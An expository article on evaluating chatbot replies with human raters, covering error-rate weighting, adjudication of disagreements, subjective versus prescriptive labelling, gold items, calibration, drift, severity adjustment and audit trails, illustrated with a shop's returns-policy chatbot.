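A majority vote gives careless and careful raters equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, where doctors may write down the same patient's history differently.

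Suppose raters A, B and C each judge the same 700 replies, and B and C have identical totals. The table groups the replies by which raters failed them. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a reply in each group is bad.

| Who failed the reply | Number of replies | Chance it is bad, first round | Chance it is bad, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 46 | 98% | 98% |
| A and one other | 98 | 79% | 92% |
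| Only A | 61 | 22% | 74% |
| B and C, but not A | 24 | 52% | 21% |
| Only B or only C | 162 | 8% | 6% |
| Nobody | 309 | 1% | 2% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Treat the majority verdict as the truth for now. The majority failed 168 replies, or 24%, and passed 532.
2. Compare each rater with that provisional truth. A failed 144 of the 168 "bad" replies (86%) and 61 of the 532 "good" ones (11%). B failed 119 of the bad ones (71%) and 81 of the good ones (15%), as did C.
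3. Use these rates to work out the chance that each reply is bad. For a reply that only A failed, multiply the share of bad replies by the chance that A fails a bad reply and that B and C both pass it: 0.24 × 0.857 × 0.292 × 0.292 = 0.0175. The same sum for a good reply is 0.76 × 0.115 × 0.848 × 0.848 = 0.063. The chance that the reply is bad is therefore 0.0175 / (0.0175 + 0.063), or about 22%.
4. Estimate the raters' rates again, counting each of these replies as 22% bad and 78% good. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

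Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes many rounds. Its final estimates are that A catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, while B and C each catch 50% and wrongly fail 20%. The method now overrules the majority by failing the 61 replies that only A failed and passing the 24 that only A passed. The estimated share of bad replies rises from 24% to 29%.

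If these estimates are correct, the majority verdict is wrong on 88 of the 700 replies and the weighted verdict on 45. The weighted verdict matches A's on every reply, so A alone would also have been wrong on 45. Judging everything three times produced no better verdicts than A's, but it showed the shop that A is the rater to trust. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly point out that researchers who want just one trustworthy rater still need a way to know that the rater is trustworthy.

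The method can also use raters whose judgments a majority vote would waste. Passonneau and Carpenter explain that a rater who is always harsh still provides information, because the calculation adjusts for the harshness. A rater whose verdicts are unrelated to the replies gets no weight. They tried the method on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 raters per sentence, at less than half the cost of using trained raters. In most sentences, it assigned the word a meaning with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. However, that certainty is the method's own estimate and depends on its assumptions being sound.

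The most important assumption is that raters err independently, given the quality of the reply. If B and C both still believe the returns period is 60 days, they will agree about late returns, and their agreement can lead the calculation to overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of A, who knows the rule. The method also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on easy and hard replies, that raters are on the whole better than chance, and that each reply has one right verdict.

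The data often cannot show whether raters' errors are independent, as the method assumes. For pass/fail verdicts, the method has to estimate two error rates per rater and the share of bad replies. With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent figures, so the problem has no unique solution. With three raters, there are seven of each, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but not to test the assumption.

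### Settling disagreements

Most labelling operations use a simpler method than Dawid and Skene's. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists the usual choices and finds that majority voting is often hard to outperform. Having a person inspect conflicting labels is slow and expensive, but they can correct mistakes as well as break ties.

A common way to save work is to have two raters judge every reply and bring in a third only when they disagree. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the third is needed for 32% of replies. If the third rater judges without seeing the earlier verdicts, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. If the third rater does see them, the result may depend on which colleague is more senior or gave the better explanation.

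An expert can replace the third rater. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments, had two people label each comment, a senior validator review their disagreements, and a small panel handle the difficult cases. But an expert who sees only disagreements cannot correct mistakes that both raters make. If the raters' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of replies, so even an infallible expert would raise the shop's accuracy only to 96%. If 10% of replies misled every rater, accuracy would reach only 88.9%, barely above the 86.9% of a simple three-way vote.

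Raters can also discuss their disagreements, which works best when one has spotted something the other missed and can point to it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately, then discussed their differences and resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which the paper takes as a sign that contradictions in a text are easy to overlook. Discussion is less dependable when there is nothing to point to. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that the outcome can depend on whether the participants know how to argue, treat each other as collaborators and make a compatible group.

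Agreement between raters has to be measured before they discuss an output, because discussion turns their separate verdicts into a joint one. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this when they built the hand-labelled set for their audit of research papers. Their raters' separate answers matched 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. The raters then conferred, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement measured after the discussion would have been close to 100% whether the original labels were good or bad. When raters confer throughout the work, their later verdicts are not independent either, because what they settle about one reply affects how they judge the next.

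### Errors that nobody disagreed about

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for mistakes that ordinary adjudication leaves uncorrected. They collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, 140 of them from a model they had instructed to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked which sections of each answer contained errors. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 check the same sections. Two new groups, general practitioners and fact-checkers, separately reviewed 834 of the sections, nearly all because the raters had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

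The original raters missed most of the errors. Individually, they caught 21% of the errors in the final labels based on the general practitioners' decisions and 20% of the errors in those based on the fact-checkers' decisions. They all agreed on 1,339 sections and marked an error in just six of them. Only GPT-5 reported an error in another 389 sections.

At that detection rate, a majority vote would have caught fewer errors than a single rater. If three raters each have a 21% chance of spotting an error and work independently, at least two of them will spot it only 11% of the time, but at least one will spot it 51% of the time. A team that is looking for failures should therefore investigate anything that any rater reports. This rule produces more false alarms, but they were fairly rare here, since the general practitioners upheld 87% of the raters' reports.

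The incomplete labels also made GPT-5 seem much worse at detecting errors than it was. Only 2% of its error reports were correct when judged against the sections on which all the original raters agreed, compared with 90% when judged against the labels corrected by either group of adjudicators. The 90% figure is slightly inflated because GPT-5's reports were used to help choose which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, the share was just over 80%.

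The adjudicators did not always agree either. When two general practitioners reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because almost every section they saw contained an error. Fact-checkers agreed with each other 67% of the time.

The general practitioners also changed their minds after reading comments from the original raters and GPT-5. They reported an error in 65% of their initial judgements, and in a further 20% after reading the comments. Some of these changes were surely corrections, since in 12% of judgements the practitioner had first said the section needed research. But Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment can be wrong. Because the practitioners recorded a verdict before they saw any comments, the study at least shows how often the comments changed it.

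Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, also used language models to review answers that the raters had approved. An answer went back to the raters if at least four of five models rejected it. The models did not review answers that the raters had rejected, so this check could catch raters being too lenient but not too harsh.

### Prescribing a standard or recording opinions

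Unlike the examples so far, many judgements of model outputs have no single right verdict, so a rater whom the majority outvotes may not have made a mistake. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that task designers should choose between two aims. In prescriptive labelling, designers write down one standard and ask raters to apply it regardless of their own views. In descriptive labelling, they ask raters for their own views, much as in a survey.

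Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by having 60 people mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, another 20 followed detailed guidelines on what counted as hate speech, and the last 20 had only a short definition. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. People given only the short definition evidently fell back on their own views.

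A kappa of 0.20 indicates a problem in a prescriptive task, because either the raters misapplied the rules or the rules were inadequate. In a descriptive task, it may simply mean that the raters hold different views.

Röttger and colleagues think that many datasets neither reflect a consistent standard nor describe people's opinions. The organisers give vague instructions, collect labels that mix rule-following with personal opinion, and then take a majority vote.

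Disagreement between raters is more informative for some questions about model outputs than for others. Kraus and Kroll arrange tasks on a scale with three levels. The first level covers things anyone can observe, such as whether a chatbot's reply contains a tracking link. The second covers patterns that guidelines can define, apart from some borderline cases, such as whether the reply answers the customer's question. The third covers judgements that draw on the rater's own experience and beliefs, such as whether the reply is sexist. They treat disagreement at the first level as noise to remove, and disagreement further along the scale increasingly as information to keep.

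Chen and colleagues built this decision into the judging. Their raters assessed answers to questions about public issues in 14 languages, and first decided whether each issue was one of consensus or pluralism. On a consensus issue, an answer failed if it strayed from the accepted position or excused wrongdoing. On a plural issue, it failed if it left out important perspectives or pushed one side. This avoids penalising a chatbot for declining to take sides on a contested question. But people may disagree about which questions are contested, and that first decision determines which criteria apply.

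### Telling carelessness from real disagreement

The right response to a disagreement depends on what caused it. Researchers commonly separate random variation from systematic disagreement, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does, following Krippendorff. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme that covers causes in the material, the task and the raters. Three causes are particularly important for model outputs.

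The simplest cause of disagreement between raters is carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a chatbot that was asked for a way to find a generator of a mathematical group and recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who skims may well prefer that confident answer to a better one. Pointing out the mistake should be enough to change the rater's verdict.

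Attentive raters can disagree because the rubric is unclear or inconsistent. Suppose a medical chatbot gives sound advice but cites a paper that does not exist. Cecil and Freedman told the original raters that checking references was not part of their task, but told the general practitioners that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. Both groups could follow their instructions and reach opposite verdicts on the same section. Comments about citations came up in 21% of the sections in which the general practitioners found an error, so the original raters may have "missed" some errors because they were not asked to look for them.

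Other disagreements come from the raters' values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists methods. Two raters can read both responses carefully, understand the instructions and still disagree about which is better. Explaining the task further will not resolve this, although the organisers can decide which response they want the model to give.

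Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common such causes are, using two large collections of human preferences between model responses. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. After leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

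They then read samples of these disagreements and recorded every likely cause. Length was the most common, affecting 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and raters had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Errors in the responses affected 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Overall, the researchers attribute more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request.

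This is good evidence that not every dissenting vote is a mistake. The 75% figure is less certain, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters for their reasons. If a tired rater clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the difference in length would still look like the cause of the disagreement. Three of the researchers classified the same 100 disagreements, and their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was just under 0.6.

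A labelling operation can learn more about why its raters disagree by asking them. If a rater changes the verdict on a second reading, or cannot give a reason for it, carelessness is likely. If two raters explain that they understood a rule differently, the rule needs rewriting. If both describe the reply and the rule in the same way but still disagree, they probably have different values or tastes.

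Rewriting a rule can raise agreement even when unclear wording was not the only cause of disagreement. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement on a question where people's own opinions differed widely. People applied a common rule, and there is no reason to think their opinions changed.

### Who can decide, and for whom

When the task is prescriptive, the shop may leave the standard to its head of customer support, because the shop is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Röttger and colleagues compare this to a social media company that needs its moderators to apply its content policy. They add that a written standard is visible, so other people can examine and challenge it. This is not possible when the standard exists only in the expert's head.

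The head of customer support cannot settle on her own whether customers find the chatbot warm. After years of reading complaints, she may predict their reactions well, but the shop could check her prediction by asking them. Suppose 60% of customers would call a certain reply warm. One person's yes-or-no verdict would not show that customers are divided. If the shop asks five randomly chosen customers, the majority will say "not warm" 32% of the time. With 101 customers, that chance falls to about 2%.

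This is why Röttger and colleagues say that capturing the range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the population of interest. One study they cite gathered opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 posts. Five employees are a poor substitute, however carefully they work, because they aren't a sample of the shop's customers and their shared training has taught them to judge alike.

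A majority label also hides how divided the raters were, since a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each model reply, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the replies. An automated grader that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 against the human label on the unanimous replies, 0.80 on those with a majority and 0.755 on those with only a plurality. The paper concludes that disagreement marks the difficult cases. The human label may also be doubtful in some of these cases, which would make some of the grader's "errors" defensible answers.

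Discarding the individual votes can also affect how developers train models. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses, favoured one response almost as decisively when people had disagreed about which was better as when they had agreed. A language model trained on those scores would learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement. Other researchers could not easily have found this in the original HelpSteer2 release, which left out the examples with high disagreement.

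### Recovering a minority's answer

Keeping every vote solves this problem but keeps the careless ones too. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove the careless votes and keep the real disagreement. Their method extends the idea behind Dawid and Skene's. It assumes that each item has one right answer for each group of raters, such as younger and older people, rather than one for everyone, and estimates how often each rater fails to give their own group's answer.

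They first tested it on 150 simulated raters whose true opinions they knew. The majority group had 80% of the raters and the minority group had 20%, and they labelled 500 items with five labels per item. The tests varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. As the groups disagreed more, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method remained accurate for the majority's opinions but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The new method recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an established method that assumes a single right answer.

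If the two groups disagree about an item and everyone answers sincerely, a majority vote among five raters drawn from an 80/20 mix will return the minority's answer only about 6% of the time. On 33% of items, none of the five raters will belong to the minority, so no method can recover that group's opinion from the votes on the item.

Results on real data were less clear. Ivey and colleagues took people's ratings of how polite or offensive texts were and trained models to predict the spread of opinion within each demographic group. Their method improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The texts were not model outputs, so it remains uncertain how well the method would separate noise from disagreement about a chatbot's replies. The method also treats anyone who differs from their demographic group as unreliable, which would be unfair to a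 customer whose taste in chatbots has nothing to do with age.

The size of each group matters more than the total number of raters. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's opinions with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. If the shop wants to know how its older customers judge the chatbot and few of its raters are older, it should recruit more older raters instead of adding raters at random.

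## How are many raters held to one standard?

To check whether its chatbot follows the returns policy, the shop needs every rater to apply the same rule the same way. A written rubric is not enough, because people read rules differently, forget them and get tired.

Before labelling begins, the organisers of a labelling operation pilot the rubric, revise it, test applicants, and hold a calibration round in which everyone judges the same outputs and compares answers. Once the work begins, they mix in gold items, which are outputs with an agreed answer, and retrain or remove raters who get too many wrong. They repeat some of these checks later to see whether standards have drifted.

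### Piloting and revising the rubric

A pilot mostly reveals faults in the rubric. Suppose two of the shop's raters disagree about every reply that explains the refund rules but omits the link to the form. Adding a sentence about missing links to the rubric will help, whereas asking the raters to be more careful won't. It will also remove the difference in severity between them, because one rater was harsher only about the missing link, which the rubric did not cover. The organisers should also read some of the replies that everyone passed, since these may show that the rubric lacks something important, such as a rule about invented fees.

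A good revision often replaces a vague quality with something raters can do. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied chatbots that comfort users instead of helping them, for example by telling someone who has just lost a job to take time to process it, without mentioning unemployment benefits. Whether a response is too soothing is partly a matter of taste. Under their rubric, raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge what is left. The response scores 0 or 1 if the rest is still a complete answer, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains.

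Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 responses themselves, but they caution that two people who develop a rubric together are almost certain to agree on it. So they recruited two outside raters to score 191 of the responses. On the deletion test, the outsiders' weighted kappa, which counts wide disagreements as worse than narrow ones, was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for Ariel and Laban on the same responses. This is good evidence that the agreement came from the written rubric and not just from the pair's conversations about it. The shop could run the same check by giving its rubric to two people who didn't help write it.

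### Testing applicants

A qualification test keeps out people who can't or won't apply the rubric, so it mainly reduces individual mistakes. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* used one before 14 raters labelled about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative. People wrote these comments, but a similar procedure would suit a chatbot's replies. The researchers refined their guidelines during a pilot, finalised them, and then admitted only raters who reached a kappa of at least 0.65. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

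Every rater passed the test, so it excluded nobody, although preparing for it may have taught them something. The threshold, a kappa of 0.65, was also fairly low. If the test had the same mix of labels as the finished dataset, a rater could qualify by agreeing on only 78% of comments.

The raters' later work was probably at about that level. The paper gives a kappa of 0.73 for the main labelling, but also reports that the two raters of each comment initially agreed 78.4% of the time. With the dataset's mix of labels, that is a kappa of about 0.66.

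Applicants also know they are taking a test, so the result shows how well they can judge when they are trying. They may judge less well when they are tired at the end of a work week.

### Calibration rounds

Calibration is meant to bring harsh and lenient raters closer together and expose rules they have understood differently. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, used calibration in a study of whether chatbots that offer mental health support encourage users to rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a rubric with 20 attributes, such as how directive a response is, and agreed on the gold answers. Seven graduate students with clinical training then scored a set of conversations independently, attended a workshop on their disagreements and scored a second set. Each student gave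 up to 400 scores per round.

| Reviewer | Agreement with gold answers, round 1 | Round 2 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues dropped reviewer 7 and took the other six reviewers' gains as confirmation that calibration worked. The workshop may well have helped, but this design cannot rule out other causes. The second set contained different conversations, which may have been easier, and the reviewers had had more practice. People with low scores on one test also tend to do better on the next, because bad luck accounts for part of a low score. Reviewers 5 and 6, who gained the most, were among the three lowest scorers in round 1.

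A comparison group that scored both sets without attending the workshop would have shown how much improvement to expect from practice, luck and easier conversations. Seven reviewers are too few to split into two reliable groups, but about half of them could at least have scored the sets in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty roughly cancelled out.

The smaller changes could easily be due to chance. With 400 scores per round and agreement of about 76%, the standard error of a reviewer's change is about three percentage points, and more if scores on the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. So reviewer 4's gain of 0.8 points and reviewer 7's loss of 0.9 do not show that one learned from the workshop and the other did not. Reviewer 7's agreement in round 2 was seven points below anyone else's, which was a better reason to drop that reviewer. Doing so raised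 the panel's average from 77.4% to 78.8% without improving anyone's judgment.

The project spent 55 of its 218 hours of human work on preparation, which consisted of writing the manual, training the reviewers and running the workshops.

### Gold items during the work

Once raters start on real outputs, gold items can identify raters who have become careless or misunderstood a rule. Unlike comparisons between raters, gold items can also reveal a mistake that every rater makes, provided the gold answer is right.

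Heeba Khan, an engineer at the health AI company Qure.ai, uses previously annotated recordings to check a team of three that transcribes, translates and extracts facts from calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan explains that three people who all mishear the same word will agree perfectly. Each batch of 30 recordings therefore includes three that doctors or other trusted colleagues have already annotated, and the annotators don't know which three. Khan suggests that statistics can make up for shared mistakes in a team of thirty, but they can't if all thirty have learned the wrong rule.

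A few gold items reveal little about any one rater. If a labelling operation tested raters on ten gold items and removed everyone who scored below eight, it would lose about 32% of the raters who are right 80% of the time and keep a sixth of those who are right only 60% of the time.

| Gold items | Pass mark | Chance that an 80% rater fails | Chance that a 60% rater passes | Outputs judged if 2% are gold |
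|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 32% | 17% | 500 |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% | 500 |
| 50 | 35 | 3% | 10% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 70 | under 1% | 2% | 5,000 |

Lowering the pass mark protects good raters but lets more poor ones through. Only more gold items reduce both errors.

In the Bangladeshi project, 2% of comments were gold. If the 14 raters shared the work equally, each labelled about 28,500 comments, including about 570 gold items. That is enough to judge a rater over the whole eight-month project, but it comes to only about 16 a week, too few to tell whether a low weekly score reflects worse work or chance. Khan's annotators meet gold items five times as often, but they spend a tenth of their time on recordings that already have an answer. A project that can include only a few gold items should treat one low score as a reason to check the rater's other work, and wait for more evidence before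 removing anyone.

### Retraining and removal

When a rater scores low, the pattern of mistakes can help the organisers decide what to do. A rater who misjudges every late return probably needs to hear the returns policy again. Scattered mistakes are more likely to come from haste or inattention. If most of the team gets the same gold item wrong, the organisers should check the answer and the rubric before they retrain anyone.

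When a rater's agreement on gold items fell too low in the Bangladeshi project, the researchers paused the rater, retrained them on the kinds of comment that had caused trouble, and made them requalify. They also reviewed the affected batches and relabelled them where necessary. Retraining alone would have left existing mistakes in the data. With 2% gold items, a rater who suddenly becomes careless could judge several hundred outputs before their score clearly showed it.

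Ordinary outputs need checking as well. On the hotline project, a reviewer who finds a fault sends the work back with a comment instead of correcting it, so that the annotator can avoid the same mistake next time. The Bangladeshi researchers checked their finished labels by having two senior colleagues, who had taken no part in settling disagreements, relabel 2,000 comments without seeing the earlier answers. Their answers matched 94.2% of the final labels. This suggests that careless errors were rare, but colleagues who apply the same guidelines will probably repeat any mistakes the guidelines contain.

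### Checking for drift

A rater's severity can change while their score on gold items stays the same. Suppose that in January a rater gets 90 out of 100 gold items right and makes ten errors, passing five bad replies and failing five good ones. In April the rater again gets 90 right, but passes one bad reply and fails nine good ones. Organisers should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately so that they can see that the rater has become harsher.

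A whole team can drift together while its members still agree with one another. To detect this, the labelling operation could keep a set of replies from the first month and mix some of them into each later month's work. If the team passed 80% of the repeated replies in January and 90% of them in June, its standard has become more lenient. The set needs to be large enough that no rater sees the same replies repeatedly.

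When gold answers change, raters' scores can change even if their work has not. Khan's system saves a copy of each gold answer when it enters a rater's batch, along with the pass mark that applied. If a doctor later corrects the answer, the scores annotators have already received stay the same. This makes old scores fair and traceable, but somebody still has to retire answers that are no longer right. After the shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, for example, a rater who follows the new policy could lose marks on a gold item based on the old one.

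### Adjusting scores for severity

Some difference in severity usually survives training. Organisers can try to remove it afterwards by converting each rater's scores to z-scores:

z = (score − rater's average score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores are spread. Suppose two raters each score three replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

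| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Rater B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

If the two sets of replies are equally good, rater A is more lenient than rater B and uses more of the scale. The z-scores correct for both habits, so A's 8 and B's 5 become the same score.

But suppose the raters are equally severe, and A judged only the shop's new chatbot while B judged only the old one. A's scores are then higher because the new chatbot is better. The adjustment gives both chatbots an average of zero, which erases the improvement.

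If the imbalance is only partial, subtracting each rater's average from their scores erases part of the difference between the chatbots. Suppose the new chatbot is three points better, 80% of the replies rater A scores come from the new chatbot, and 80% of rater B's come from the old one. A's average will be 1.8 points higher than B's only because A saw more good replies. After the subtraction, the measured difference between the chatbots falls from 3 points to 1.92.

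The adjustment is therefore safest when each rater judges a large random mixture of outputs from every system. If that isn't possible, the raters should all judge some of the same outputs, so the organisers can estimate severity from those. In either case, z-scores are suitable only for comparisons. Every rater's z-scores average zero however good the chatbot is, so they can't show that 90% of its replies are acceptable.

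Gold answers give a more direct estimate of severity, because the organisers can see whether a rater scores above or below them. In Badawi and colleagues' second round, one reviewer averaged 0.12 points below the gold answers and another 0.11 above, on scales with a maximum of 1 or 2. Five of the six remaining reviewers scored low on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the panel was unlikely to exaggerate the chatbots' risks. That conclusion is doubtful because the scales run in different directions. A low score for tentativeness means the response was directive, which counts as a greater risk. The researchers would have to make all the scales run the same way before they could measure severity.

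### When the agreed answer is wrong

Gold answers contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them. Suppose a rater and the person who wrote the gold answers each give the right pass/fail verdict 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A labelling operation that requires 85% agreement would probably remove this rater eventually, although the rater is as accurate as the person who wrote the gold answers. If the two make the same mistakes, the rater will score 100%.

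Gold items can also be too easy, because organisers prefer replies with a clear right answer and raters make more mistakes on the others. A rater who is right on 95% of clear replies and 60% of borderline ones would score 95% on a gold set of only clear replies. If a fifth of ordinary replies are borderline, that rater's real accuracy is 88%.

Raters who recognise hidden gold items can take extra care over them and rush everything else. An item is easy to recognise if it comes up repeatedly, looks different from the surrounding work or circulates among raters. Khan compares gold items to mystery shoppers, who keep shop assistants attentive because any customer might be an inspector. The comparison holds only while the assistants can't identify the inspectors.

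Training and testing can also teach raters to predict the organisers' answers instead of using their own judgement. Suppose a polite reply invents a handling fee, and whoever wrote the gold answer missed the fee and passed the reply. A rater who spots such errors but is often marked wrong for it may stop reporting them. Raters therefore need a way to challenge a gold answer, and the shop should correct the answer when they are right. They also need a way to say they are unsure. Khan warns that annotators without one will make up an answer, and nobody will be able to tell.

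High agreement after training is weak evidence that the standard is sound. Badawi and colleagues found that the experts' gold answer was among the reviewers' most common answers in 84.1% of cases, and concluded that the experts' views were representative of the reviewers'. But the reviewers had learned the rubric from a manual written by the same experts, so the training may have produced much of that agreement. Clinicians who had never seen the manual would have provided a more independent test. When a labelling operation wants raters' own opinions, such as whether a reply feels warm, scoring raters against a gold answer would penalise them for answering honestly.

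### Raters who use language models

A rater may have a language model do the judging. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) reports that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used it on evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use.

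These dismissals show that the agencies catch some people who use AI, but not how many they miss. Measuring that would require a test with a known number of AI-assisted judgements. The problem probably extends well beyond one company. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier research whose title states that crowd workers "widely use large language models for text production tasks". AI use is harder to detect in pass/fail verdicts than in writing tasks, because a verdict contains no text to check for signs of machine writing.

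Gold items test whether a verdict is right, regardless of who or what produced it. A rater who pastes each reply into a capable model may do better on most of them than a colleague who reads carefully. But several raters may use the same model and make the same mistakes. If two of the shop's raters secretly relied on a grader like the one in Im's study, which consistently overlooked breaches of policy, they would agree almost perfectly and might both pass the headphones reply. If the shop then tested an automated grader against their labels, it would unknowingly be comparing one model with another.

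The shop could make such raters easier to spot by choosing gold items that models tend to misjudge. Polite conversations that break policy would catch someone who relies on a model that doesn't know the policy. The gold set should also include plenty of correct conversations, since a model that has the policy may be too strict, as Im found. But a careless rater could make either mistake without AI, so a poor result falls well short of proof that the rater cheated. It is a reason to ask them how they reached their verdicts.

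### Time, training and unclear targets

Some mistakes have more to do with the job than with the person doing it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of the workers who were given estimated completion times felt that these were often too short to do the task accurately. The organisations also list unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time among workers' problems.

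The survey's percentages may not apply to raters in general. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with the most to complain about. The respondents included content moderators and people who rate search results, as well as people who evaluate language models. Still, the workers describe specific conditions that could cause each kind of error.

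A tight time limit increases random slips and can also lead raters to make the same mistake. Suppose the shop allows a minute per reply, and looking up the date of an order takes 40 seconds. Raters who want to keep up will skip the lookup and pass any polite reply about a late return. Because they all make the same mistake, their agreement will remain high. Poor training is more likely to make some raters stricter than others, because each rater fills the gaps in the instructions with a personal standard. Raters who don't know how the company measures their work have a reason to give the answer they expect most of their colleagues to give.

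The shop could test whether time is the problem by giving the same raters two similar batches, one with the usual limit and one without, with half the raters starting on each. If accuracy on gold items rises from 80% to 90% without the limit, the shop should allow more time. Replacing the raters would achieve little, since the new ones would have the same limit, and it would mean more training. Respondents to the survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and an operation with such turnover has to keep qualifying and calibrating new people to maintain its standard.

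## What does an audit trail prove?

When raters leave, the reasons for their judgements are lost unless somebody has written them down. An audit trail is a record that lets another person trace how a rater reached a judgement and who changed it later. Khan's team on the Mozambican health hotline began without one. Their tool kept one annotation per recording, which any logged-in user could overwrite. If two colleagues had disagreed about a word, nobody could have found out afterwards. Khan thought this was fine for three trusted teammates, but not for people paid by the batch.

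### One disputed judgement

Suppose the online shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 on 1 May. In July, the finance manager asks why the headphones reply, in which the chatbot sent a return label for a 40-day-old order, once counted as a pass. The shop has kept this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Full conversation of 3 June, with the order date |
| Model version | Chatbot version 12 |
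| Rubric version | Version 3, written in March |
| First rater | R2, trained on returns, qualified in March |
| First judgement | Pass, 9 June, 10:14. "Polite, label sent, inside 60 days" |
| Second rater | R5, trained on returns, qualified in May |
| Second judgement | Fail, 9 June, 15:40. "Returns period is 30 days now" |
| Adjudication | Team leader, 10 June: pass. "Rubric 3 gives 60 days" |
| Later change | Head of customer support, 16 June: fail. "Rubric 3 out of date, see version 4" |

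The manager can see that R5 was right and that the team leader overruled R5 by applying an outdated rubric. Retraining R2 would not have fixed the cause. The shop can also list every late return that its raters judged under version 3 after 1 May, and judge those replies again. If the trail did not record the rubric version, the shop would have to recheck all its June judgements.

The trail should keep the first judgements separate from the team leader's decision. If the tool had replaced R5's "fail" with the team leader's "pass", the two raters would appear to have agreed, and the shop would have overestimated how often its raters agree. A reviewer could use the recorded times to spot a rater who got through 60 long conversations in ten minutes. The trail also has to include the full conversation so that someone else can re-judge the reply.

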